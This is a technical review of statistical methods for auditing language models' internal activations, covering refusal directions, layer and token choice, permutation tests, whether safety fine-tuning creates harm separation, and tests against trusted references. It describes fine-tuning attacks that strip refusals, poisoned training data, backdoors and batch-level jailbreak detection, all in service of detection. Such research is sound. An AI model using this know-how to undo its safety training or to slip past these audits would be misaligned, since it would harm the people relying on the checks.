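Removing the direction with a large separation often had little effect on refusal. Lee and colleagues removed several candidate directions, one at a time, from a single layer in each of six models. Removing the contrastive direction clearly reduced refusals only in Mistral-7B-v0.2, where they fell from 31% to 9%. In Llama-3.1-8B they rose from 14% to 17%, a difference well within chance. Removing the refusal direction clearly reduced refusals in three of the six models. These single-layer edits don't rule out a larger effect from removing a direction throughout the model.

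The paper's fine-tuning test trained models on up to 200 harmless Alpaca examples and measured their compliance with harmful requests. Of the five models that were safe before training, Gemma had the lowest fragility score (a combination of separation, depth and distance from the refusal direction) and was the only one to finish below 100% compliance, averaging 68% over three runs. But a score unrelated to fragility would rank Gemma lowest one time in five by chance, and Gemma had reached 100% compliance after less training.

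### Layers and token positions

In the chat-format experiment, separation peaked anywhere from layer 1 of 32 to layer 46 of 48. Lee and colleagues warn that an early peak may reflect the input's format rather than anything the model uses to refuse. They also found that different model families arrange the same prompts similarly but at different depths, so an auditor can't assume that the best layer for Llama is also the best for Gemma.

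*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports a steadier pattern. On 500 prompts from the WildGuardMix dataset, the average position of harmful prompts along a harm direction rose at every layer from 8 to 32, while harmless prompts stayed within one standard deviation of zero. This can be consistent with the scattered peaks. Activations often grow from layer to layer, so the distance between the means can keep rising while the separation, which is that distance divided by the spread, levels off or falls.

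Separation also depends on token position. In Lee and colleagues' check of five chat-formatted models, it was 2.78 to 7.35 at the last token, 1.98 to 4.63 for the average of all tokens, and at most 0.27 at the first token. The first token can't reflect the request that follows it, so it makes a useful negative control.

The best position also depends on the kind of prompt. Fomin tested the classifier on datasets left out of training, using activations from either the end of the user's message or the last template token before the reply. At the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, it caught 43% of HarmBench requests from the end of the message and 65% from the template token. For LLMail, a set of malicious instructions hidden in emails, it caught 71% from the end of the message and 29% from the template token.

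The effect of changing the layer also varied by dataset. Moving from the final layer, 31, to layer 19 raised detection of AdvBench requests from 91% to 94%. On BIPIA, which mostly contains instructions hidden in emails, code and tables, accuracy fell from 63% to 7%. These figures use a fixed cut-off, so shifts in the scores may explain some of the changes. No layer or position was best for every dataset.

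### Correcting for the search

Testing every layer and reporting only the best result raises the false positive rate. If an auditor tests 32 layers at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. Neighbouring layers are strongly correlated because each adds an update to the same running sum, so the true chance is lower, but it can still be far above 5%.

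Dividing the threshold by 32 is safe but wastes power when layers are so alike. A permutation test can account for the correlation directly:

1. Compute the separation at every layer and token position under consideration, and keep the largest.
2. Shuffle the labels once, apply the same shuffle at every layer and position, refit any directions, and again keep the largest.
3. Repeat step 2 at least 999 times. The p-value is the share of these largest values, counting the real one, that match or exceed the real one.

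The auditor runs the same search on every shuffle as on the real data. That search should include every chat format, pooling method and prompt set the auditor tried, not just those in the final report.

This corrects the p-value but not the size of the reported separation. Suppose there is no true difference, and the auditor fixes a direction for each layer in advance and uses 16 prompts per group. Each separation then has a standard deviation of about 0.35, and the largest of 32 independent ones averages about 0.73. Lee and colleagues likewise correct their PERMANOVA p-values for multiple layers, but not their peak separations. An auditor can estimate the size fairly by choosing the layer and position on one set of prompts and measuring the separation on another.

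### Fitting and measuring on the same prompts

Messenger's scanner finds the direction between the two group means, then uses the same prompts to measure how far apart the groups are along it. Even when the groups have the same distribution, their sample means differ by chance, and the fitted direction points along that difference.

The size of this bias depends on the effective dimension, the number of directions that carry appreciable variance. Suppose we draw n harmful and n harmless prompts independently, not in pairs, and the two sets of activations have the same distribution. Let T be the sum of the variances along the principal directions and S the sum of the squares of those variances. The effective dimension is T²/S.

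- Each sample mean has a total variance of T/n, so the squared distance between the two means averages 2T/n.
- The line between the means leans towards high-variance directions, in proportion to their variance. The variance of the activations along it is therefore about S/T.
- Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives

separation ≈ √(2T/n) / √(S/T) = √(2 × effective dimension / n)

With an effective dimension of 100 and 16 prompts per group, the typical chance separation is √12.5, or about 3.5, so a model that did not distinguish harmful from harmless prompts would score around the scanner's pass mark. The figure falls to 1.4 with 100 prompts per group and 0.6 with 500. The approximation is rougher when a single coordinate dominates. The earlier example with one outlier coordinate had an effective dimension of 98, but its typical chance separation with 16 prompts per group is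 nearly 5.

Chen and Qin (2010) show in *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing* that the excess distance comes from each data point's product with itself, which is included in the squared distance between two sample means. Their statistic, the U from the earlier sample-size calculation, leaves these products out.

The bias also hides real differences between models. With 16 prompts per group, 100 directions of equal variance and a true separation of 1, the same-sample estimate is about √(1 + 12.5) = 3.7, barely above the 3.5 expected with no difference. Measuring on fresh prompts removes the upward bias but underestimates the separation, because the direction fitted on so few prompts is noisy. The held-out separation would average only about 0.27.

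Messenger's own results suggest that the bias was smaller in practice. Two Llama base models scored 0.48 and 0.69 with the same method. If the prompts were independent, scores that low would require an effective dimension below 4 under the formula. But the prompts were paired, which could also explain the low scores. The explosive-device and birdhouse questions, for instance, share most of their words, so much of the random variation in their activations may cancel when the scanner subtracts one mean from the other.

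Messenger acknowledges the upward bias and recommends reporting the lower end of a bootstrap interval, computed by redrawing the 16 pairs many times with replacement. This is more cautious, but each redraw still uses the same prompts for fitting and measurement. A permutation test that swaps labels within pairs gives a valid p-value, provided it refits the direction after every shuffle.

### Prompts that share a template

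These calculations treat each prompt as independent evidence. Many prompt sets are made by filling in the endings of templates such as "Write a tutorial on how to …". Two prompts from the same template tend to produce similar activations, so the second adds less information than the first.

Suppose the auditor has 500 harmful prompts, made from 50 templates with 10 prompts each. Along the direction of interest, the correlation between two prompts from the same template is 0.3. The standard formula for clustered samples gives

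effective number of prompts = 500 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3) = 500 / 3.7 ≈ 135

If the harmless prompts have the same structure, an ordinary two-sided test along that direction will underestimate the random variation in the difference between the means by a factor of 1.9, so its false-positive rate will be about 31% instead of 5%. The same-sample bias also rises, from 0.6 to about 1.2 if the effective dimension is 100 and the correlation is similar in every direction.

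The auditor would gain much more from new templates than from more rewordings, which hardly help. With 100 prompts per template, the auditor would have 5,000 prompts but only as much information as 163 independent ones, and no number of rewordings could raise that above 50/0.3, or about 167.

The template should be the unit of analysis. If each template contains only harmful or only harmless prompts, a permutation test should shuffle labels between whole templates. If a template contains both, the test should swap the labels of all its prompts together. A bootstrap should resample whole templates. A held-out split should keep each template on one side so that the classifier isn't tested on rewordings of its training prompts.

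Public benchmarks have this problem too. *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested its defence on a 50-request subset of AdvBench because the full list repeats some harmful behaviours. Fomin found that activations are more similar between prompts from the same dataset (average similarity 0.75) than between prompts from different datasets (0.66).

For a claim about harmful prompts in general, the right unit of analysis may be the source of the prompts rather than the individual prompt. Lee and colleagues used three harmful sources and two harmless ones. Five sources can be divided into groups of three and two in only 10 ways, so a permutation test that shuffled whole sources could never produce a p-value below 0.1. Their very small p-values apply to new prompts from those five sources. An auditor who wants to generalise to new sources needs to sample more sources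 rather than more prompts from each.

### Small samples and conflicting findings

Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Researchers have disagreed about whether these prompts take effect in early, middle or late layers, and whether the change is gradual or abrupt. Gao and colleagues attribute the disagreement to small samples, typically of about 100 prompts.

One study ran 32,507 harmless, harmful and jailbreak prompts through Vicuna-7B, an open chat model with 32 layers, and repeated two earlier analyses with more data. With 100 prompts of each type, a two-dimensional plot of the first layer showed a straight boundary between harmful and harmless prompts, with most jailbreaks on the harmless side. With 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts, the boundary was no longer straight, and about half the jailbreaks fell among the harmful prompts. At a late layer, jailbreaks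 looked like harmless prompts when the sample had 60 prompts of each type, but were separate from both other groups when it had 500 of each.

This is good evidence that plots of 100 prompts can mislead, but weaker evidence that sample size explains the whole dispute. Gao and colleagues note that the earlier studies also measured different things, including raw activations and the words that a model's intermediate layers would predict, and their own large analysis used only one model.

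They also conclude that harmful and harmless activations overlap in most layers and that no straight boundary separates them. They base this on two-dimensional projections, which can make groups overlap even when they are well separated in the full space. Lee and colleagues' linear probes, which used all the dimensions, classified 90% to 96% of held-out prompts correctly, although in different models. The 32,507 prompts are also far from independent, because all the jailbreaks came from applying seven attack methods to AdvBench requests.

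## Does safety fine-tuning create the difference?

Base models already separate the harmful and harmless prompts in common benchmarks fairly well, and safety fine-tuning usually widens the gap. An auditor therefore has to measure how much the gap grew before attributing any of it to fine-tuning.

### Why training on refusals should separate prompts

In 2024, Samyak Jain and colleagues found that safety fine-tuning makes small changes to a model's weights that group unsafe inputs into a separate cluster. Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a mathematical reason to expect this clustering in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*. They argue that the usual training methods estimate how far apart good and bad responses are, and that this separates safe prompts from unsafe ones.

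The argument is easiest to follow for binary classifier optimisation (BCO), which trains on prompts with responses marked good or bad. If a prompt asks how to build a bomb, a refusal is marked good and instructions are marked bad, and these labels are swapped if it asks how to build a birdhouse. D⁺ denotes the distribution of good responses and D⁻ the distribution of bad ones.

Training starts from a reference model, π_ref, and adjusts a copy of it, π. Each response y to a prompt x has an implicit reward,

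r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

which is positive if the response has become more likely than it was. The constant β sets the scale. In simplified form, BCO minimises

L = −(average of log σ(r) over D⁺) − (average of log σ(−r) over D⁻)

where σ(r) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ) turns the reward into a number between 0 and 1. An ordinary classifier has the same loss, with σ(r) as its estimate of the probability that a response is good.

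If a response has probability p⁺ under D⁺ and p⁻ under D⁻, it contributes −p⁺ log σ(r) − p⁻ log(1 − σ(r)) to the loss. That is smallest when σ(r) = p⁺/(p⁺ + p⁻), or equivalently when r = log(p⁺/p⁻). Substituting this value for every response gives

minimum L = log 4 − 2 × JS(D⁺, D⁻)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and log 2 when they don't overlap. A fully trained model's loss therefore estimates the divergence between good and bad responses. In their conference slides, Haldar and colleagues list a similar result for KTO, another common method, whose loss estimates the total variation distance.

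Suppose refusals make up 90% of the good responses to the bomb question and 10% of the bad ones. The best reward for refusing is log 9, or 2.2, and the best reward for complying is −2.2. The divergence is 0.37, and the loss falls from 1.39 before training to 0.65. The signs of the rewards are reversed for the birdhouse question. So the trained model's responses depend on whether the prompt is safe, which is why the slides describe training as implicitly solving a classification problem.

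### What the argument assumes

The proof assumes that training reaches the best possible loss and that the reward can take any value. In practice the reward is limited because the model's probabilities for all responses to a prompt must add up to 1. If the reference model already refuses half the time and β is 1, training can at most double the probability of a refusal, so the reward for refusing can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, which is well short of 2.2. Real responses are long strings of text with tiny probabilities, so their rewards can be larger, but the equality is still approximate. Training would still push the model towards refusing the bomb question.

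Inferring a difference in activations from a difference in responses is less secure. A model computes the first token of its reply from the final layer's activation at the last token of its input, so if it begins refusals and helpful answers differently, those activations must differ too. But this doesn't show that activations differ at earlier layers or earlier tokens, or that the base model lacked the separation.

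### Measurements before and after training

Haldar and colleagues measure the separation between safe and harmful prompts in the final layer's activations at the last token, where their argument is strongest. They reduce these activations to their main directions of variation and compute the Bhattacharyya distance between the safe and harmful clusters. This distance is −log ∫√(pq), where p and q are the clusters' densities, so it is zero for identical clusters and grows as they overlap less. For two bell curves with the same spread whose means are s standard deviations apart, it equals s²/8.

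In *f-GRPO & Beyond*, Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement on two Qwen2.5 base models. They trained each on harmful prompts paired with refusals and harmless prompts paired with helpful answers. They also tested reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own responses and a second model scores them. The standard method is GRPO, and their variant, f-GRPO, estimates a divergence between responses that score above and below average.

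| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.48 | 1.16 |
| DPO | 5.77 | 2.95 |
| KTO | 5.99 | 4.48 |
| BCO | 8.53 | 9.36 |
| Direct training with six other losses | 8.29–17.33 | 11.61–22.11 |
| f-GRPO, six versions | 4.02–6.44 | 3.39–5.75 |
| Direct training and f-GRPO combined, six versions | 9.74–18.04 | 10.96–20.08 |
| GRPO | 4.62 | 0.66 |

The distance rose in 43 of the 44 trained models. This is better evidence than a comparison of public releases, because each trained model started from the same base and the researchers controlled what it learned. The exception, the 1.5B model after GRPO, also fits the theory. It refused even a question about how recycling reduces a carbon footprint, and a model can refuse everything without separating prompts by safety.

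The replication isn't independent, since four of its five authors also wrote the 2025 paper. Its table also gives no margins of error. Papernotes' *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, a summary of the original paper, lists earlier results for Qwen2.5-1.5B of 4.10 for DPO, 4.25 for KTO and 11.77 for BCO. The BCO figure differs from the later one by 2.4, so small gaps between methods may not reflect real differences.

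Before any safety training, the distance between the 7B model's groups is already 2.48. If the clusters were bell curves with equal spread, this would put them about 4.5 standard deviations apart, and the best cut-off between them would misclassify only about 1% of prompts. Under the same assumption, BCO would raise the separation to 8.3 standard deviations. The distance more than triples while the separation doesn't quite double, because the distance grows with the square of the separation.

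### Base models that do as well as their tuned versions

Other studies find that the difference between harmful and harmless prompts does not grow from base to chat models. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, took 200 harmless prompts, found the main direction in which their activations vary, and scored new prompts by how unusual their angle to that direction was. On AdvBench and Alpaca, the AUROC was 0.964 for the base version of Qwen3.5-0.8B and 0.950 for the chat version. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the figures were 0.959 and 0.942.

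*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a slight difference in the opposite direction. Three base models scored 0.907 to 0.944, and their safety-trained relatives scored 0.946 to 0.976 on the same prompts. Word counts alone scored 0.834 to 0.846.

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) falls in between. It divides the space of activations into regions around example prompts and checks whether each region contains only harmful prompts. The base versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B separated some harmful prompts by topic, but not cleanly. After instruction tuning, at least 98% of Llama's harmful prompts were in regions with only harmful prompts from layer 12 onwards, and Gemma reached 99.2% at layer 18. Tuning gathered Gemma's harmful prompts into a few large regions but divided Llama's more finely.

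Messenger reports by far the largest effect. The two Llama base models scored below 0.7 standard deviations, while most instruction-tuned models scored between 3.8 and 8.4. Two Dolphin models, whose developers filtered refusals out of the training data, scored only 1.1 to 1.3. These models had learned to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so their low scores suggest that refusal training in particular produces the separation. But their training data differed from the official chat models' in many other ways, and all the scores come from 16 pairs of prompts.

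### Why the studies disagree

The prompts are probably the main reason. AdvBench and Alpaca differ in topic, phrasing and punctuation, all of which a base model represents. Messenger's pairs share much of their wording, so a base model has fewer differences to represent. If this explanation is right, pretraining produces most of the separation between unmatched prompts, and fine-tuning contributes a larger share when the prompts are matched. An auditor could check this by running both kinds of prompt through one base model and its fine-tuned version.

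Prompt format can also create a difference unrelated to training. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compares 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. It reads the tuned models' activations in chat format, at the point where the answer begins, and the base models' activations at the last token of the input. This choice is reasonable because base models haven't learned to use chat markers, but it changes the format along with the model. In Lee and colleagues' earlier experiments, chat format alone more than doubled one Mistral model's separation. An auditor could wrongly attribute an effect of that size to fine-tuning. To avoid this, an auditor should run both models in both formats and compare them within each format.

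The apparent effect of fine-tuning also depends on the measure. Once the groups barely overlap, AUROC can hardly rise, but the Bhattacharyya distance keeps growing as they move further apart. Haldar and colleagues' description suggests that they compute this distance only from the main directions of variation. If so, it will miss a base model's separation along a minor direction, and fine-tuning could increase the distance just by making that direction more prominent.

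### A difference in differences

The claim that fine-tuning increased the separation needs a test of its own. Suppose that along some direction, harmful prompts average 3 and harmless ones average 1 in the base model, and that these averages become 7 and 2 after fine-tuning. Harmful prompts moved by 4 and harmless ones by 1, so the effect on the gap is

(7 − 3) − (2 − 1) = 3

Economists call this a difference in differences. They use it to estimate a policy's effect by comparing the change in a place that adopted the policy with the change in a place that didn't. Here the change on harmless prompts measures how far fine-tuning moves activations in general, for instance because the model has learned to reply as an assistant.

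Testing each model separately and comparing the p-values doesn't show whether safety fine-tuning created the difference. With 50 prompts per group and a direction chosen in advance, a separation of 0.45 in the tuned model gives a p-value of about 0.02, and a separation of 0.35 in the base model gives about 0.08. Only the tuned model's result is significant at the 5% level. But the separation grew by 0.10, and the standard error of that change is about 0.28 if the two estimates are independent, so the data are consistent with no growth.

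A suitable procedure would be:

1. Run identical prompts, in identical format, through both models.
2. Use half the prompts to choose a layer and fit a direction in each model.
3. Measure both separations on the other half, in standard deviations, and subtract the base model's from the tuned model's.
4. Redraw the held-out prompts with replacement at least 1,000 times, keeping each prompt's two activations together, and repeat the subtraction each time.

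The middle 95% of the results gives an approximate interval for the growth in separation. The auditor should again keep matched pairs and templates whole. The auditor wants to know whether one model separates the groups more than the other, so shuffling the labels "harmful" and "harmless" would be the wrong method, because it simulates the case where neither model separates them.

Keeping each prompt's two activations together usually makes the test more sensitive, because a prompt that is hard to classify in one model tends to be hard in the other. Suppose the true separation grows from 3 to 4, the scores are normally distributed, and the directions are fixed in advance. The auditor then needs about 80 held-out prompts per group for 80% power if the two separation estimates are independent, and about 40 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

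Resampling prompts accounts for the choice of prompts but not for the randomness of training. *DANGERLENS* (2026) compares pairs of models on the same prompts, keeping the prompts paired and treating each training run as one observation. An auditor with one base model and one tuned model can draw a conclusion about those two models, but a developer needs to train several copies to claim that a training method increases separation.

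### What else changed between the two models

Even a clear increase in separation from the earlier checkpoint to the later one could come from instruction-following training rather than safety training. Some pairs of models come closer to isolating safety training. For example, *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, with RealSafe-R1-7B, which had further safety training on about 10,000 harmful requests and 5,000 jailbreak prompts.

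A control property can help when no such pair exists. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) took eight chat models that already refused most harmful requests and fine-tuned them on harmless data, such as general instructions or maths problems. Of the 138 resulting models, 84 complied with harmful requests at a rate at least 10 percentage points higher than before. For each original model, they trained one linear probe to predict whether a request was harmful and another, as a control, to predict whether it was long. They then applied both probes unchanged to that model's fine-tuned versions.

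The table gives the median share of the original separation that remained. The request's last token comes before the chat markers, and the template's last token comes after them, just before the reply.

| Probe and position | Refusals weakened | Refusals largely kept |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, request's last token | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Harm, template's last token | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Length, request's last token | 0.99 | 0.99 |
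| Length, template's last token | 0.58 | 0.72 |

At the template's last token, the length probe lost more than a quarter of its separation, although the training had nothing to do with length. An auditor who measured only harm might have attributed all of the harm probe's loss to weaker refusals. The harm probe still tracked refusals much more closely than the length probe did. In all eight models, every version with weakened refusals kept less of the harm separation than every version without weakened refusals.

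These experiments weaken refusals instead of creating them, so they are indirect evidence about safety fine-tuning, and the probes don't show what caused the change. But the results fit the theory, which predicts separation where the reply begins and makes no prediction about the end of the request. An auditor who tests only the request's last token could miss a large effect of safety fine-tuning that appears a few tokens later.

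### Activations on different scales

Fine-tuning can change the size of all of a model's activations, which would also change the raw distance between group means. Measuring that distance in standard deviations corrects for this, as does using angles, which ignore the length of each activation. But a separation in standard deviations can change because the means moved or because the spread changed, so the auditor should report both the distance between means and the spread. In Cao and colleagues' models with weakened refusals, the distance between the group means at the template's last token fell to 0.53 of its original size, and the spread grew by a factor of 1.30.

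Expressing the separation in standard deviations doesn't remove the bias from fitting and measuring on the same prompts. With 16 prompts per group, a model that doesn't separate the groups will show a separation of about 1.1 standard deviations if its effective dimension is 10, and about 2.5 if it is 50. If fine-tuning raised the effective dimension from 10 to 50, the separation would appear to grow by 1.4 standard deviations. PERMANOVA has a related problem with R², the share of variation that lies between the groups. *Effect-Size Estimation and Confounding-Aware Permutations for PERMANOVA* (2026) finds that R² is inflated in many designs even when the groups don't differ, and advises against using it unadjusted when samples are small.

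The auditor also has to decide whether to use the same direction in both models. Fitting a new direction in each model tests whether the information is present anywhere, while reusing the old one tests whether it is still in the same place. When Cao and colleagues fitted new probes to the models with weakened refusals, the median share of separation that remained at the template's last token rose from 0.38 to 0.67. Much of the apparent loss was therefore a change in how the information was arranged. To test whether fine-tuning increased the separation, the auditor should fit a separate direction in each model.

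### When both classifiers are nearly perfect

Classifier accuracy is a poor measure of growth when the base model already does well. If scores follow bell curves with equal spread, a separation of s standard deviations gives the following results with the best cut-off:

| Separation | AUROC | Accuracy | Expected errors in 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.760 | 69.1% | 309 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 84.1% | 159 |
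| 4 | 0.998 | 97.7% | 23 |
| 6 | 0.99999 | 99.9% | 1 |
| 8 | Almost exactly 1 | 99.997% | 0.03 |

Growth from 1 to 2 would prevent 150 errors, while growth from 6 to 8 would prevent about one. A test on accuracy would almost never detect the second change, even if it were real. Llorente-Saguer's comparison of AdvBench with XSTest has this problem. All six models, base and tuned, had an AUROC of 1.000, so the scores can't show whether tuning made a difference. The prompts may have made the task too easy, since XSTest consists mostly of questions and AdvBench of commands.

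Cao and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing separations instead. The harm probe's AUROC at the template's last token never fell below 0.981, even in models that had lost more than half of their original separation. A fall in separation from 8 standard deviations to 3 would lower AUROC only to about 0.98.

Harder prompts also leave more room to detect a change. Cao and colleagues tested their probes on requests from sources they hadn't used for training, where the original models' AUROC against ordinary requests was only 0.83 to 0.96. On these requests, the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 0.84 of the original separation at the request's last token, where fine-tuning had seemed to have no effect, and 0.46 at the template's last token. An auditor comparing base and tuned models should likewise choose prompts that the base model separates imperfectly, without looking at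 the tuned model's results.

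## What can the tests detect when there is a trusted reference?

With a trusted reference, an auditor can detect changes that a comparison of harmful and harmless prompts would miss. The reference can be an approved version of the model or a record of normal traffic. If it is an approved model, the auditor runs the same prompts through both versions, so any differences in activations come from changes made to the model since the approved version, not from the prompts' topic, length or style.

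### The same prompts through two models

For each prompt x, the auditor subtracts the approved model's activation from the new model's:

Δh(x) = h_new(x) − h_approved(x)

Suppose that scores along some direction vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, and that an update raises scores by an average of 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across prompts. An auditor who used different prompts for each model would need about 1,570 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the change. With the same prompts in both models, the auditor could run a t-test on the differences and would need only 10 prompts. The corresponding permutation test randomly swaps the two models' labels within each prompt, and each swap flips the sign of that prompt's difference.

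Comparing a model's activations with those of a trusted reference only works if the two are versions of one model, because the same coordinate represents different things in separately trained models. Even then, almost any change to the weights moves almost every activation, so a significant result means little. An auditor who only wants to know whether two models are identical can compare the files. It is more useful to test whether the activations moved further than harmless updates would move them, or in a worse direction.

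Lee and colleagues' study of attacks on refusal shows what a reference adds. They fine-tuned six chat models on 100 harmful examples each, which cut refusals from over 90% to at most 6%. They then applied linear probes trained on the original models, unchanged, to the attacked ones. Across 72 combinations of model, training run and layer, the probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.750 to 0.995. But in 49 of the 72, the probe's original cut-off classified no more than 60% of prompts correctly.

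Both results are possible because the scores of harmful and harmless prompts can move together. For example, if harmful prompts average 5 in the original model and harmless ones average 1, the cut-off might be 3. If the attack lowers these averages to 2 and −2, the gap is still 4, but nearly all prompts score below the cut-off. A test of harmful against harmless prompts gives the same result as before, and so does the difference-in-differences test. Comparing each prompt with its own score in the original model reveals the shift of 3. In the experiment, the further the average score had moved, the worse the old cut-off performed (rank correlation −0.80).

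### CANARY

Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, used paired activations to look for contaminated training data. The scenario is a company that receives a fine-tuned model, has the original, and suspects that someone slipped harmful examples into the training set. The method takes 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts from the model's domain and works as follows:

1. Record the last-token activation at a middle layer of both models, and subtract.
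2. Pass the difference through a sparse autoencoder, a network trained on the original model's activations to rebuild each one from a few directions in a large dictionary.
3. Drop the directions that seem to carry style and formatting.
4. Square the length of what is left, and average over the prompts.

The auditor compares this score with the scores of models fine-tuned on clean data. Most experiments used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, fine-tuned on medical advice of which 1% to 20% was harmful. In the table, an AUROC of 0.5 means the score can't distinguish the model from one fine-tuned on clean data.

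| Model and training | Share of altered data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, harmful advice | 1–20% | 1.000 |
| Qwen, harmful advice in clinical language | 2–15% | 1.000 |
| Qwen, noise added to the weight updates | 2–15% | 0.953–0.980 |
| Qwen, training limited to a small adapter | 2–15% | 0.815–0.862 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, harmful advice | 5% | About 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-2B, harmful advice | 10% | 1.000 |
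| Qwen, harmless legal persona | Same range as harmful advice | About 0.5 |
| Qwen, random tokens | Same range as harmful advice | About 0.5 |

For comparison, Parekh generated text while exaggerating the difference between the two models' next-token predictions. This produced no harmful answers until contamination reached 7.5%, when 4 of 30 answers (13.3%) were harmful. If the lower contamination levels were also tested on 30 prompts, the comparison is weaker than it looks, because finding no harmful answers in 30 is consistent with a true harmful-answer rate of nearly 10%.

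The result also doesn't show that tests on activations beat every test on outputs. In a separate task, picking out harmful prompts, a simple comparison of the two models' next-token probabilities matched CANARY's AUROC of 0.96. Parekh doesn't report how well that comparison detects contaminated models.

The separation between contaminated and clean models grew little with the amount of harmful data, from 3.28 standard deviations at 1% contamination to 3.67 at 20%. If the score were proportional to contamination, the separation at 20% would have been about 66. Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable contamination assumes that proportionality, so its estimate of about 0.3% for Qwen is doubtful. The score may level off at very low contamination, or it may respond to something else that the contaminated runs share. Either way, it is a poor guide to how much harmful data a model has seen.

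The near-chance results for the legal persona and random tokens mean that this training moved the score about as far as clean medical fine-tuning did, not that it left the activations unchanged.

Other work suggests that harmless training can leave easily detectable traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the activations of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with those of their originals on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. The average difference was often enough to identify the training topic. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, translating the difference into words gave "Culinary". Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace. Similar dilution may partly explain why CANARY gave no signal for the legal persona, which made up at most a fifth of the training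 data. However, the methods differ, because CANARY also filters the difference and compares it with other fine-tuned models.

### Betting on a change in behaviour

Auditors without access to activations can make the same paired comparison on a model's outputs. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He et al., 2025) presents a test that sends each prompt to both models and scores each reply between 0 and 1, for instance for toxicity. The test is sequential, so the auditor can check the result after every batch and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

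Checking an ordinary test repeatedly would inflate its false-positive rate. Richter and colleagues avoid this by treating the test as a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier batches, bets on how the two models' scores will differ, and each new prompt multiplies the wealth by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

where b is the approved model's score, b′ is the new model's score, and ε is the amount of change the auditor will tolerate. The auditor reports a change if the wealth ever reaches 20.

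If the models differ by no more than ε, the average of φ(b) − φ(b′) is at most ε. The numerator then averages at most 1 + ε, which is at most exp(ε), so the wealth isn't expected to grow. By Ville's inequality, the wealth then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The false-positive rate is therefore at most 5%, no matter when the auditor stops.

If ε is 0 and the wealth grows by a steady 2% per prompt, it reaches 20 after 152 prompts. Raising ε to 0.0072 increases this to 238 prompts. If ε is above about 0.02, the wealth shrinks and the test never reports a change.

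Richter and colleagues tried the test on three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned away each model's safety training, saved 10 checkpoints along the way, and compared these with the original. With up to 2,000 prompts and ε at 0, the test detected the Llama checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for checkpoints that differed more from the original. When they compared each original model with itself using different random seeds, the false-positive rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts.

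The test can only find changes in the behaviour the auditor scores, on the prompts the auditor sends. Richter and colleagues say it isn't designed for backdoors, where a model misbehaves only after a rare trigger. An activation test would also struggle to detect a backdoor if the trigger never appears in the prompts, unless installing the backdoor also changed how the model processes ordinary text. The betting method would work on activations, since it needs only a number between 0 and 1 for each prompt and model.

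### A record of normal traffic as the reference

A company that runs a chatbot may want to know whether its users have changed while the model has stayed the same. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes comparing the hidden states of a batch of incoming prompts with those of an attack-free reference set. Most defences inspect one prompt at a time, and attackers can get past them by repeatedly adjusting a prompt. On the llama3-jailbreaks dataset, the test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. It also identifies which features of the activations distinguish the attacks. These features showed two nearly perpendicular groups of jailbreaks, one that wraps the request in scaffolding and one that asks directly, which conflicts with the idea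 of a single refusal direction.

Attacks are hard to find in a batch because ordinary requests dilute them. Suppose attacks score 3 standard deviations above normal prompts along a known direction. If they make up 10% of a batch, they raise its average by 0.3 standard deviations, and the auditor needs a batch of about 90 prompts for 80% power. At 2%, they raise it by only 0.06, and the auditor needs about 1,800.

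A test that looks for small crowded regions can do better than one that compares averages. Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*, developed one for scientific data and other uses. It places a handful of Gaussian bumps in the space and moves them towards places where the new batch is denser than the reference. In effect it learns a function f, the log of the ratio between the two densities, and computes

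t = 2 × (sum of f over the new batch − expected sum of (eᶠ − 1) under the reference)

If the reference predicts 10 prompts in a region and the batch has 20, the best value of f in that region is log 2, and the region adds 2 × (20 × 0.693 − 10) = 7.7 to t. That would give a p-value below 0.01 if the region had been chosen in advance. But the test uses the bumps to search for the most crowded region. To correct for this, Grosso and colleagues rerun the whole search on many resampled batches with no anomalies and compare the real t with those results. They do this at several bump widths and calibrate the combined result in the same way.

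In one experiment, they replaced 2% to 20% of the lines in 1,000-line batches from Dante's *Divine Comedy* with lines written by a language model, and measured how often the test detected the replacements. They used text embeddings, not a chatbot's activations.

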